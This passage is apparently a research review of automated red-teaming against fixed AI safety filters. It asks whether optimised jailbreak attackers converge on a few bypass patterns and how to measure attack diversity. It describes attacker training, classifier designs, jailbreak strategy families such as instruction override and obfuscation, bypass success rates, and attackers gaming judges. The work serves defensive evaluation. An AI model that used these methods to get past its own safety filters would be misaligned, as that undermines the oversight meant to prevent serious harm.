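# Whether attacks optimised against a fixed safety filter find the same few bypass patterns

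## The question, the parts of an attack and three meanings of convergence

A safety filter for a language model decides whether to let a request or its answer through. Developers use these filters to keep people from getting help with weapons, computer intrusion and other serious harms. Attackers look for harmful inputs that the filter wrongly passes, commonly called "jailbreaks", and programs now do much of this search. A program writes candidate attacks, records which succeed and uses the results to write the next ones. If the filter stays the same, the program can continue until its budget runs out.

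The successful attacks from such a search often look very similar. This may be because the filter has only a few weaknesses, or because it has many and the search settled on one that worked well. A defender who mistakes the second case for the first will probably overrate the filter.

### Two kinds of filter

A fixed filter is a safety classifier or a refusal-trained model whose weights do not change during an attack. A refusal-trained model uses the same weights to answer some questions and decline others. A standalone filter is a separate classifier whose only output is a verdict on text written by someone else.

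*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a standalone system built at Anthropic. One classifier scores the user's input. Another scores the guarded model's output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the system cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold. The guarded model also has its own refusal training, but without the classifiers it refused only 14 percent of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts. With them, the system refused over 95 percent.

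In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later replaced the input classifier with one that scores the answer together with the request. They also added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only the exchanges it flags to a second stage that uses more. In their final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activations as its input, so the filter is only partly standalone.

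### One cycle of an optimised attack

The cycle starts with a harmful request from a fixed list. The attacker, which may be a search procedure or a trained model, writes an input meant to get that request past the filter. The filter blocks the input or lets it through. If the input passes, the model behind the filter answers, and a judge (a classifier or a person) decides whether the answer provides what the harmful request asked for. The attacker uses this verdict, the success signal, to adjust, and the cycle repeats.

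*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives a complete example. The experiment ran for 24 iterations. In each one, the attacker, a language model with 14 billion parameters, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all. The defender, a smaller open model trained to refuse, answered every attack, and a classifier returned a 1 if the attack succeeded and a 0 if it failed. The attacker then received one training update. Tava kept the defender frozen in one arm and updated it against the successful attacks in two others. The frozen arm is an attack on a fixed filter in the sense used above.

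The success rate is either the share of attacks that the judge records as successful or the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. The two can differ a good deal. After 12 iterations against the frozen defender, 61 percent of the attacks on a separate panel of 26 requests succeeded, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on every request.

The attacker optimises whatever the judge rewards, so an error by the judge can look like an error by the filter. Tava relied on a single classifier, and no human audited its decisions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it. Sharma's group graded answers against a rubric, a list of the technical points that a useful answer would contain.

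Getting past a standalone filter does not guarantee a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on their earlier classifiers and found that the guarded model's accuracy on hard science questions dropped from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. If we counted only whether an attack got past the classifiers, the two would look equally good.

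### How a trained attacker learns, and how to tell its attacks apart

Attackers can search in several ways, including gradient-based optimisation and evolutionary algorithms, but much recent work uses reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. A success reward is 1 if the judge records a success and 0 otherwise, regardless of how varied the outputs are. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Perez and colleagues (2022), who trained one language model to attack another and took the reward from a toxicity classifier.

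The usual training method is now group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and the method scores each one against the group's average. If *rᵢ* is the reward of attack *i*, *r̄* the group's mean reward and *σ* its standard deviation, the attack's advantage is

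*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *σ*.

If four attacks in a group of 16 succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The update raises the probability of tokens in attacks with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attacks with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much in one update, and a KL penalty grows as the attacker's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Tava gave that penalty a weight of only 0.005.

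Researchers mostly use text embeddings to measure whether attacks have become alike. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, computes from a text. Texts with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The average cosine distance over all pairs of attacks on one request measures how varied those attacks are. In Tava's frozen arm, this average fell from 0.211 before training to 0.108 after 24 iterations. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is the trained attacker's average divided by the untrained attacker's, here about one half.

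Embeddings reflect the topic of an attack more strongly than its method. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of attacks that shared a request, a strategy or both. With one encoder and one list of strategies, pairs that shared both had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. The average fell to 0.65 when only the strategy differed and to 0.35 when only the request differed. An average across different requests therefore mostly measures how varied the requests are. Even on a single request, a real change of strategy changes the similarity only slightly.

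### Three claims that go by one name

"The attacks converge" can mean that one attacker's outputs become more alike as it trains. This is narrowing, and researchers have reported it repeatedly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks into 35 published strategies. Of 248 attacks from an attacker trained alone, 214 (86.3 percent) used the same strategy. An attacker trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other, kept a balanced mix of strategies.

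Convergence can also mean that independent attacks arrive at the same bypass patterns despite starting from different random seeds or using different methods. A bypass pattern is a group of successful attacks that count as one under a stated rule. A single run cannot establish this kind of convergence, even if its outputs are very similar.

Narrowing describes a search, but the claim may instead be about the filter itself. The filter's error region is the set of all harmful inputs that it wrongly passes, including those nobody has found. This region may contain few patterns or many.

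As an invented example, suppose a filter has exactly three bypass patterns, A, B and C, and lets through 60 percent of the attacker's harmful inputs written in A and 50 percent of those written in B or C. The attacker starts by using all three equally often, so its overall success rate is 53 percent. If each new batch of attacks has the same mix of patterns as the successes in the previous batch, the ratios of A to B and A to C both grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 every round. A makes up 37.5 percent of the attacks after one round, 76 percent after ten and 95 percent after twenty. GRPO does not follow this rule exactly, but it also favours the more successful pattern, because attacks from that pattern have a higher advantage on average in a group with mixed results.

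By the twentieth round the attacker uses pattern A almost exclusively, though B and C still work against the filter. This narrowing raises the success rate only from 53 percent to a little under 60 percent. The attacker shifts to A because A has a success edge, meaning that it succeeds somewhat more often than the alternatives. Rewarding only success turns a small edge into near-total reliance on one pattern.

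In this example, five runs from the same starting attacker would probably all converge on A, and an evaluator might conclude that A is the filter's only weakness. An attacker that rarely wrote A at the start could settle on B instead. If the defender blocked A, luck in the early rounds would decide whether each run settled on B or C, so runs would start to disagree even though fewer patterns now got past the filter. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from agreement between runs alone whether the filter has few or many bypass patterns.

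Tava's frozen arm resembled the invented filter, in that the attacks narrowed although the defender never changed. Over the last four iterations, between 80 and 92 percent of the training attacks began with the most common four-word opening. Over the last six, attacks with that opening succeeded 60 percent of the time, and attacks without it succeeded 47 percent of the time. The parallel is imperfect. Attacks that open differently may share a strategy, so we can't infer from the 47 percent how many other patterns worked. Part of the 13-point difference may also have come from practice, because an attacker that writes one kind of attack thousands of times may get better at it. The arm was only a single run, but in it the attacks lost most of their variety while the rarer ones still succeeded about half the time.

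### What depends on the answer

If the error region contains only a few patterns, a defender can find and block them and be nearly done. But in the three-pattern example, a perfect block on A, the only pattern the trained attacker uses, still leaves two patterns that succeed half the time. The attacker would need some rounds to switch to them, and until then the block would look more effective than it is.

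Training the filter on the attacks found raises a similar problem, because a filter can learn only from the failures in its training data. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives this as a reason to keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that had collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. The success rate of attacks fell from 23.7 to 1.7 percent on WildGuardTest, a standard safety benchmark, but only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent on a collection of jailbreaks in a quite different style. They suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the gap, though they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

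Red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to break a system, can miss attacks that exist. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack an intermediate version of their classifiers. Across 569,000 queries, the testers found five serious vulnerabilities but no universal attack, meaning one that draws answers to all the target questions in the detail that an unguarded model would give. Experts outside that programme did find universal attacks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

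FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, words its negative results with this in mind. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers 1,500 composite attacks on leading models. Where none of them opened up a whole domain of harmful requests, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one that does. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a bound of about $14,000 for two models. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test left out attacks that adjust after each refusal. It therefore gives little guidance on how the same models would fare against an optimised attacker.

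### Which filters researchers have attacked

The main limit of the evidence is that most recent experiments attack refusal-trained models and have a judge score the answers. Tava, Bullwinkel's group and Song's group all attacked models of this kind. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open-source safeguard pipeline to attack, and noted that little earlier work had evaluated or attacked such pipelines. *Peer Pressure* (2026), one of the exceptions, trains an attacker to rewrite prompts so that they get past a guard model. Training raised the attacker's success rate against an external guard from 12.4 to 27.8 percent.

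Findings from refusal-trained models may not carry over to standalone filters. When a judge records a success against a refusal-trained model, the model has both failed to refuse and written something harmful enough to count. One pattern may therefore succeed more often than another because it draws fuller answers, even if both avoid refusal equally often. A standalone classifier can be tested without mixing these two effects, because it scores every input and the evaluator can record that score directly. It may also make errors on different inputs, because its training data are different. Sharma's group, for example, trained their classifiers on synthetic examples that included many known jailbreaking techniques. The classifiers' errors, which researchers have examined least, matter most in a system like theirs because its robustness depends largely on the classifiers.

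## Deciding what counts as one bypass pattern and measuring how alike attacks are

The number of bypass patterns a search has found depends first on how they are counted. Suppose an evaluator has collected eight successful attacks on one harmful request. No two texts are identical, so counting by exact text gives eight patterns. Counting near copies as one wording gives five, because three attacks are near copies of one another, two more are near copies of each other, and the last three resemble none of the rest. Six attacks put the request inside a story and two ask for the answer in a different format, so there are two strategy families. Suppose also that the filter was trained only on harmful requests phrased as direct questions, and that it passes all eight attacks because none of them is a direct question. Counting by the error exploited then gives one pattern.

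Each count is correct under its own rule. The table adds two more rules and is based on the assumption that near copies, and only near copies, share their opening words.

| Unit | Two attacks count as one if they | Count in the example | What the count can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | match character for character | 8 | Trivial edits count as new patterns |
| Wording | share enough short word sequences | 5 | One idea in fresh words counts twice |
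| Opening words | begin with the same few words | 5 | Texts that start alike may continue differently |
| Strategy family | get the same broad label | 2 | Quite different attacks can share a label |
| Harm topic | ask for the same kind of harm | 1 | The method of attack plays no part |
| Filter error | get through because of the same mistake | 1 | The text alone does not reveal the mistake |

A defender would ideally count filter errors, because repairing one stops every attack that depends on it. But the text of an attack doesn't show why the filter passed it. Finding out requires changing one feature of the attack at a time and recording how the filter responds. Most studies count something easier to measure, which can understate or overstate the number of errors. Two attacks from one family may get through because of different errors, and one error may let several families through, as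 in the example.

### Labelling attacks by strategy

A hundred thousand attacks are too many to label by hand, so a program usually assigns the labels. In an experiment with three training runs, done before the tracing study, Tava wrote short descriptions of seven strategy families. An encoder computed an embedding for each description and each successful attack. Each attack took the label of the nearest description if their cosine similarity was at least 0.25, and "Other" if it was lower. Every attack got exactly one label, even if it combined several techniques.

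The seven families are hypothetical framing (fiction or a thought experiment), format transformation (the content as a summary, a translation or code), instruction override (an attempt to cancel earlier rules), contextual manipulation (a harmless-looking backstory), role play (a persona), obfuscation (disguised wording) and authority claims (supposed permission or credentials). Some families overlap. A story in which a character explains something could count as hypothetical framing, role play or contextual manipulation, and a small change in wording might move it from one family to another.

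Tava's table of family shares covers 6,177 successes, and none of them fell into "Other", so the floor of 0.25 seems to have excluded nothing. The seven descriptions may have covered everything the attackers wrote, or the floor may be so low that almost any text clears it. In the second case, a new kind of attack would be given the name of the nearest old one. An evaluator could check this by running unrelated text, such as cooking questions, through the same scheme and counting how much of it gets a strategy label. Tava had no human labels to compare with.

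Song and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in each conversation. It reads turn by turn and can assign several strategies to one turn, or none. For each label it must quote at least 15 characters from that turn, and a program discards the label if the quotation does not occur there. This check removed 0.7 to 1.7 percent of labels during training. It catches invented quotations, but the model can still quote a turn accurately and assign the wrong strategy.

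The number of strategies found also depends on the length of the list used to classify them. Song's group trained their attacker with a list of seven strategies, different from Tava's seven, and evaluated it with a dictionary of 397. They did not merge similar entries in the dictionary, so two near-synonyms could count as two strategies. The same attacks can fall into at most seven families under the short list, but hundreds under the long one. A report that an attacker "used six strategies" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of strategies on the list.

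### Average distance and attack diversity retention

Distance measures avoid labels altogether. For a request *b* with *n* attacks, whose embeddings are *e₁* to *eₙ*, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

*d*(*b*) = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*)),

where the sum runs over all pairs with *i* < *j*. Eight attacks make 28 pairs. Attack diversity retention after *u* training updates is

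ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*(*b*, *u*) / Σ *d*(*b*, 0),

where both sums run over the requests with at least two valid attacks before training and at least two after *u* updates. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training.

In the second of Tava's three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so ADR was 0.137 / 0.228 = 0.60, and the attacker had lost 40 percent of its spread. Tava also drew 2,000 random samples of the requests, with replacement, and recomputed ADR on each. The middle 95 percent of the results lay between 0.54 and 0.68. This interval measures how much ADR depends on the choice of requests, but not how it might differ in another training run.

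ADR divides one sum by another, so requests whose attacks varied more at the start carry more weight. If one request falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and another stays at 0.10, ADR is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, whereas the average of the two separate ratios is 0.75. In Run 2, the median ratio for individual requests was 0.58 and attacks became more alike on 24 of the 25 requests, so a few unusual requests did not produce the result.

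However, ADR does not count patterns. Eight attacks could form two clusters of four, with identical attacks within each cluster and a distance of 0.35 between clusters. Sixteen of the 28 pairs would cross between clusters, so the average distance would be 0.20. Eight attacks that are all 0.20 from one another have the same average. The first set contains two patterns, while the second contains either eight or one, depending on how different two attacks must be to count as separate.

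### How the request distorts the distance

Song's group compared attacks that a language model wrote on instruction for 50 requests. With both encoders and both lists of strategies they tried, the embeddings depended more on the request than on the strategy. Changing only the strategy lowered the average similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

The distortion is worst when an evaluator pools attacks on different requests. With ten requests and ten attacks on each, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs combine two requests. Song and colleagues give a striking case. The attacks from one automated attacker, ADV-LLM, had an average distance of 0.305 across the requests of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. After a correction for the request, 0.004 was left. (Their formula halves the cosine distance, so their figures are not on the same scale as Tava's.)

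ADR reduces this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request, but the strategy still makes only a small difference to the distance. We can use the similarities that Song's group published to estimate how far ADR would fall if an attacker switched from a new strategy on every attempt to the same one every time. With one encoder and one list, the average distance between attacks on a request would drop from 0.351 to 0.283, a ratio of 0.81. Across the four combinations of encoder and list, the ratio ranges from 0.71 to 0.81.

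So a complete loss of strategic variety might lower ADR by only 20 to 30 percent. This is a rough estimate, since Tava used another encoder and a trained attacker rather than attacks written to order. If it is roughly right, ADR could still be 0.8 when every attack uses the same strategy. An ADR of 0.60 probably reflects other changes besides lost strategies, such as more uniform wording or longer texts.

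*CoFiBreak*, the method from Song's group, deals with the problem at two levels and uses the results as rewards while the attacker trains. At the coarse level it ignores embeddings and works from the strategy labels. If *p*(*i*, *k*) is the share of strategy *k* among the labels of attack *i*, and *q*(*k*) is the average share of *k* in the group, the main part of the attack's score is

−Σ *p*(*i*, *k*) ln *q*(*k*).

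In a group where strategy A makes up 90 percent and strategy B makes up 10 percent, an attack that uses only A scores 0.11 and an attack that uses only B scores 2.30. A smaller term lowers the score of attacks that use many strategies at once.

At the fine level, the method compares attack embeddings after using LEACE to remove information about the request. LEACE edits a set of embeddings so that no linear predictor can recover which request each attack is for. Each attack then scores 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between its edited embedding and that of any other eligible attack in the group, so a near copy scores close to zero. A second fine-level score compares the attack with those from earlier training steps. Only attacks that are already effective enough are eligible for any of these rewards, because otherwise the attacker could collect them by writing varied attacks that fail.

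The correction can change which attacker looks more varied. On AdvBench, the average distance between attacks on the same request was slightly higher for X-Teaming than for TROJail before the correction (0.267 against 0.243), but lower after it (0.212 against 0.350).

But Song's group warn that removing the request may leave nonlinear or finer-grained traces of it. The edit can also remove too much. If an attacker always uses a story for one request and a persona for another, LEACE will erase the difference in strategy along with the topic, because the strategy predicts the request. An evaluator who wants to know whether different requests need different bypasses should therefore keep the strategy labels as well.

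### Counting near copies and clusters

The simplest measure is the near-duplicate share, *m* / *n*, where *n* is the number of attacks and *m* is the number whose cosine similarity to some other attack on the same request exceeds a cutoff *c*. Tava set the cutoff at 0.95. In the invented set of eight, five attacks have a near copy, so the share is 62.5 percent. Some evaluators may instead count pairs, and then only 4 of 28 qualify, or 14 percent. A report needs to state which share it uses. Both measures miss paraphrases that follow the same template but fall below the cutoff.

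Clustering groups similar attacks even when they aren't near copies. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 attacks with each of several attackers. They grouped the successful attacks by greedy clustering at a similarity threshold of 0.7 and reported the number of clusters as the number of "unique attacks". Greedy clustering usually takes the attacks one at a time and compares each with the representatives of the existing clusters. If the similarity to a representative reaches the threshold, the attack joins that cluster. Otherwise, it becomes the representative of a new one.

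The number of clusters can depend on the order in which the attacks are processed. Suppose attack B is similar to both A and C, but A and C are not similar to each other. If A comes first, B joins its cluster and C starts a second one. If B comes first, A and C both join its cluster, so there is only one. Averaging the number of clusters over several random orders corrects for this.

The threshold is harder to choose. Kwon's group raised it step by step and found that the number of clusters soon levelled off for most attackers but kept rising steeply for their own. The ratio between two attackers' counts therefore depends on the threshold, and a curve over many thresholds is more informative than one number. The attackers could also choose what to ask for, so two successful attacks could land in different clusters because they concerned different harms, even if the same trick got both past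 the model. This means the cluster counts partly measure the range of topics.

### Harm topics, coverage and fidelity

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure breadth of topic on purpose. They start from 14 written safety policies, each describing a category of harm, and leave the attacker to invent requests that violate them. For policy *p* and language *l*, let *x*(*p*, *l*) be the number of unique successful attacks within a fixed budget. With *P* policies and *L* languages,

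coverage = (1 / *PL*) × Σ 1[*x*(*p*, *l*) > *N*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In their setting the budget is 10,000 attacks and *N* is 1,000, so a policy counts as covered once more than a tenth of the attacks on it are unique successes. An attack is unique if its highest similarity to any earlier success, measured on two-word sequences, stays below one third. They picked that threshold by inspecting examples.

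Their diversity measure takes up to 1,000 successes for each policy and language, sorts them into topic clusters by embedding, and averages the number of clusters *n*(*p*, *l*):

diversity = (1 / *PL*) × Σ *n*(*p*, *l*).

The last measure, fidelity, concerns whether attacks read like the messages of real users. It relies on perplexity, a number that is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Hu's group fine-tuned a small model on real user prompts and computed

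fidelity = (1 / *P*) × Σ (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of the attacks on policy *p*).

A value near 1 means that the attacks are about as predictable to the model as real prompts. The basic method scored 0.475 against the open model Llama 3.1 8B, so its attacks had roughly twice the perplexity of real prompts.

Improving one of these measures often worsened another. Telling the attacker to pick a different topic from that of an earlier success raised the average number of topic clusters from 196 to 225, but lowered the average success rate from 21.1 to 16.3 percent and coverage from nine policies to eight. Steering the wording strongly towards that of real users instead raised fidelity to 0.498, but lowered the success rate to 12.6 percent and the number of topic clusters to 176.

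These measures are useful to a developer who wants to know which kinds of harm a model will assist with, but they are poor counts of bypass patterns. An attacker that wraps 200 topics in the same fictional frame would score about 200 on diversity, even though a single fix to the filter might stop all of those attacks. Coverage is also crude, because it counts a policy in full if it has more than 1,000 unique successes and otherwise ignores it.

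### Weighing families by how often they occur

A bare count treats a family with one attack like a family with a thousand. Two common measures use the shares instead. If *pₖ* is the share of family *k* and there are *K* possible labels, the normalised entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* / ln *K*.

It is 0 when every attack belongs to one family and 1 when all the labels are equally common. Tava's scheme has eight labels (*K* = 8), the seven families and "Other". With "Other" always empty, the highest possible value is ln 7 / ln 8, or about 0.94.

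The concentration index, which economists know as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares:

*C* = Σ *pₖ*².

Its inverse, 1 / *C*, is the effective number of families, meaning the number of equally common families that would give the same index. In the invented set, the two families have shares of 6/8 and 2/8, so *C* is 0.625 and the effective number is 1.6. The effective number is well below two because one family is three times as common as the other. The normalised entropy under Tava's eight labels is 0.27.

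The effective number is easier to explain to someone who has to act on it. Rare labels hardly change it, so it describes what an attacker usually does well but is a poor guide to the filter's error region, because a family that makes up one percent of the successes still gets past the filter.

### A run in which the measures disagreed

In the tracing study, Tava reanalysed the three earlier runs and found one in which the attacker came to use its strategy families more evenly, while the attacks within each family became much more alike. Between the first update and the last, the concentration index fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the effective number of families rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Over the same period, the average distance between attacks with the same request and the same family fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

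This attacker's attacks became more varied if we count families and less varied if we measure distances, and both descriptions are correct. Which one matters to a defender depends on how broad the filter's errors are. By the end, the attacker was testing more errors if each one covers a whole family, but it may have been testing fewer if they are specific to particular phrasings.

I would trust the distances a little more than the family labels, because the labels come from a crude scheme. But both depend on the same encoder, so neither is an independent check on the other. Having people sort a few hundred attacks from the start and end of the run would probably settle more than another formula would.

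### Length, wording and the choice of encoder

Longer attacks on the same request tend to have more similar embeddings, even without training. Tava divided the pairs of untrained attacks into thirds by length. The average distance was between 0.239 and 0.261 in the shortest third and between 0.196 and 0.208 in the longest. Trained attackers wrote longer texts, up to about twice the original length, so some of the fall in ADR could be due to length.

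To test this, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by their average length (under 184 characters, 184 to under 244, and 244 or more) and compared trained with untrained attacks only within each band. It used only bands in which both attackers had at least 15 pairs, and weighted each band by its share of the untrained pairs. In Run 2, matching for length raised the final ADR from 0.60 to 0.67, so length explained part of the fall in ADR, but most of the fall remained.

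Matching by length works badly when lengths have shifted a lot. The longest band has no upper limit, and in the two runs other than Run 2, at least 92 percent of the trained pairs fell into it from the eleventh update onwards. Attacks of 250 and 430 characters can share that band, so some of the effect of length survives the matching. Run 2 is the most convincing case, because its attacks grew by only 16 percent and its ADR was still the lowest of the three. In the tracing study, one attacker trained with half the usual learning rate, and matching raised its ADR from 0.71 to 0.84, which removed nearly half of the apparent loss.

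Measures of word overlap fail for a different reason. Tava split each attack into its three-word sequences and computed the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The average distance started at 0.95 and stayed within a few percent of that in every arm, even though most late attacks opened with the same four words.

This happens because four opening words contain only two three-word sequences. If two attacks have 50 such sequences each and share only those two, the distance is 1 − 2/98, or 0.98. The measure was almost at its maximum from the start and could barely reflect a common opening. Before relying on any measure, an evaluator can test it on pairs whose relation is known, such as two attacks made from one template and two with nothing in common. If the scores barely differ, the measure is useless for distinguishing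 related attacks from unrelated ones.

An encoder needs the same test, because a different one may change the relative distances between attacks. In the comparison by Song's group, a change of strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07 with one encoder and by 0.09 with another, for the same attacks. Recomputing ADR with a second encoder takes little work once the attacks exist, but Tava did not do this. Song and colleagues used one encoder for the training reward and another for the final evaluation, which is a useful precaution because an attacker may learn to produce texts that one particular encoder places far apart.

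### Judge errors and invalid attacks

A judge's mistakes affect some measures far more than others. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 attacks, of which 100 truly succeed, 50 in each of two patterns. The judge recognises all 100 but also wrongly passes 1 percent of the 900 failures, which adds nine false successes. If each of the nine is unlike every other counted success, it forms its own cluster, and the number of clusters rises from 2 to 11. The effective number of patterns rises only from 2.0 to about 2.4.

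Checking the smallest clusters by hand takes little effort and is useful for two reasons. False successes may turn up as clusters with a single member, and a true success in a tiny cluster may be the only sign of a pattern that the search has neglected. Generating several answers to the same attack also helps to catch false successes. Hu and colleagues kept an attack only if all five answers from a smaller stand-in model were harmful, and people rechecked the successes against commercial models. This rule selects reliable attacks but misses some bypasses, because an attack that works one time in five is still a bypass.

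Attackers can also learn to exploit the judge. Kwon and colleagues observed that a toxicity classifier may give meaningless strings a score of 0.2 to 0.3. When they trained attackers on that score without requiring fluency, the attackers ended up producing gibberish and found no successful attacks. To prevent this, they set the reward to zero when the average probability of an attack's least probable tokens is too low.

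Such text can distort the diversity figures even if it isn't counted as a success. Random strings may lie far apart in embedding space and inflate the average distance, while repeated stock refusals make an attacker's output look less diverse. Tava therefore measured only valid attacks, which have at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and do not open with a refusal. The share of invalid attacks should be reported with the diversity figure. In Tava's runs it never exceeded 2.9 percent after an update, so excluding them can't have made much difference.

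### Comparing attackers at the same level of success

Comparing the diversity of two attackers is misleading when one succeeds much more often than the other, because an attacker that has learned nothing keeps all its variety. In the tracing study, two attackers trained against co-trained defenders, one at the normal learning rate and one at half that rate. After 12 iterations, the half-rate attacker had an ADR of 0.995 and the normal-rate attacker had 0.891, but only 16 percent of the half-rate attacker's attempts succeeded, against 50 percent of the other's. The half-rate attacker may have kept more variety because it had learned less, so the ADR difference is weak evidence that smaller steps preserve variety.

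Tava then grouped the checkpoints by success rate. Among those where between 40 and 50 percent of attacks succeeded, the average ADR was 0.75 for the attacker with the halved rate and 0.93 for the one with the normal rate, which reversed the earlier order. Each average covers only one to four checkpoints from a single run, which is too little data to conclude that smaller steps cause more narrowing. The reversal does show that comparing attackers at the same iteration can mislead.

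Cluster counts have a related problem, because an attacker cannot have more clusters than successful attacks. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, their own attacker produced 134 unique attacks on average, and Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that they used without retraining, produced 75. But their attacker succeeded in 93 percent of its 1,024 attempts, or about 948 times, which is about seven successes per cluster. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded in 7.4 percent of its attempts, or 75 times. Practically every success formed its own cluster, so its count could not have been higher.

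If we drew 75 successes at random from each attacker, Jailbreak-R1 would still have about 75 clusters, and the attacker that finds 134 clusters in total could at best equal it. Jailbreak-R1 also scores higher on a separate measure of average diversity, at 0.80 compared with 0.48. An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts may reasonably prefer the attacker that finds 134 clusters, but comparing how varied the successes are requires an equal number of successes from each attacker.

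Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species counts from samples of different sizes, and they solve it with rarefaction. Song and colleagues applied this method to attacks. They put each attacker's successes in random order 80 times, recorded how many distinct strategies had appeared after each success, and averaged the resulting curves. They could then compare two attackers at any number of successes that both had reached.

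A study can also measure either all attacks or only the successful ones. ADR covers all valid attacks, whether or not they succeed, whereas Tava's family shares cover only successes. We would rather use successes to draw conclusions about the filter, but there are often too few at the start. Tava's three untrained attackers had 20 successes between them, and none succeeded on more than six of the 26 requests. These are too few to give a reliable average distance.

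Tava built several of these safeguards into a rule, fixed before the three runs began. A run counted as narrowed only if, among other conditions, ADR and its whole 95 percent interval lay below 0.75, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen by at least ten percentage points, and at most 5 percent of attacks were invalid. The 0.75 threshold is a convention, as Tava acknowledges, and a yes-or-no result can hide considerable narrowing. The attacker with the halved learning rate finished the tracing study with an ADR of 0.71 and an interval from 0.63 to 0.78, having lost almost 30 percent of its spread. The rule would still have classed it as not narrowed, because the interval extends above 0.75.

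## What the attacker's objective predicts about few or many patterns

Attackers may narrow to fewer patterns partly because of what their training maximises. For a fixed filter, a short calculation gives the mix of patterns that each objective favours, and some idea of what a defender can infer when only one pattern is left.

This simplified model covers one harmful request and a filter with several bypass patterns. For each pattern *i*, *qᵢ* is the share of the untrained attacker's attacks that use it, *pᵢ* is the share after training, and *sᵢ* is the pattern's success rate. The filter does not change and the model leaves out any gain from practice, so each *sᵢ* is constant.

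### Success as the only goal

An attacker trained only on success maximises its overall success rate, Σ *pᵢsᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of attacks that use pattern *i* and *sᵢ* is that pattern's success rate. Suppose one pattern succeeds 60 percent of the time and all others 47 percent. Tava recorded these rates late in the frozen arm for the common opening and for other attacks, respectively. Moving one percent of all attacks to the better pattern adds 0.13 percentage points to the overall success rate. Each further move adds the same amount, so the rate reaches its maximum only when every attack uses the better pattern. If two patterns tie for best, any split between them scores equally well. Kwon and colleagues blame this objective for attackers that write a single high-reward attack most of the time.

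The calculation covers one request, and another request could have a different best pattern. But the same network generates all the attacks, so training it on one request also changes the attacks it generates for others. In Tava's frozen arm, the average distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.124, which suggests that one pattern spread across requests.

### Adding a KL penalty

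With a KL penalty of weight *b*, the attacker maximises

Σ *pᵢsᵢ* − *b* Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting shares. The shares must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each *pᵢ* to zero:

*sᵢ* − *b*[ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for *pᵢ* gives

*pᵢ* = *qᵢ* exp(*sᵢ* / *b*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation for reinforcement learning in general. The formula is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005).

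Since *Z* is the same for every pattern, the ratio of two shares is

*pᵢ* / *pⱼ* = (*qᵢ* / *qⱼ*) × exp((*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*) / *b*).

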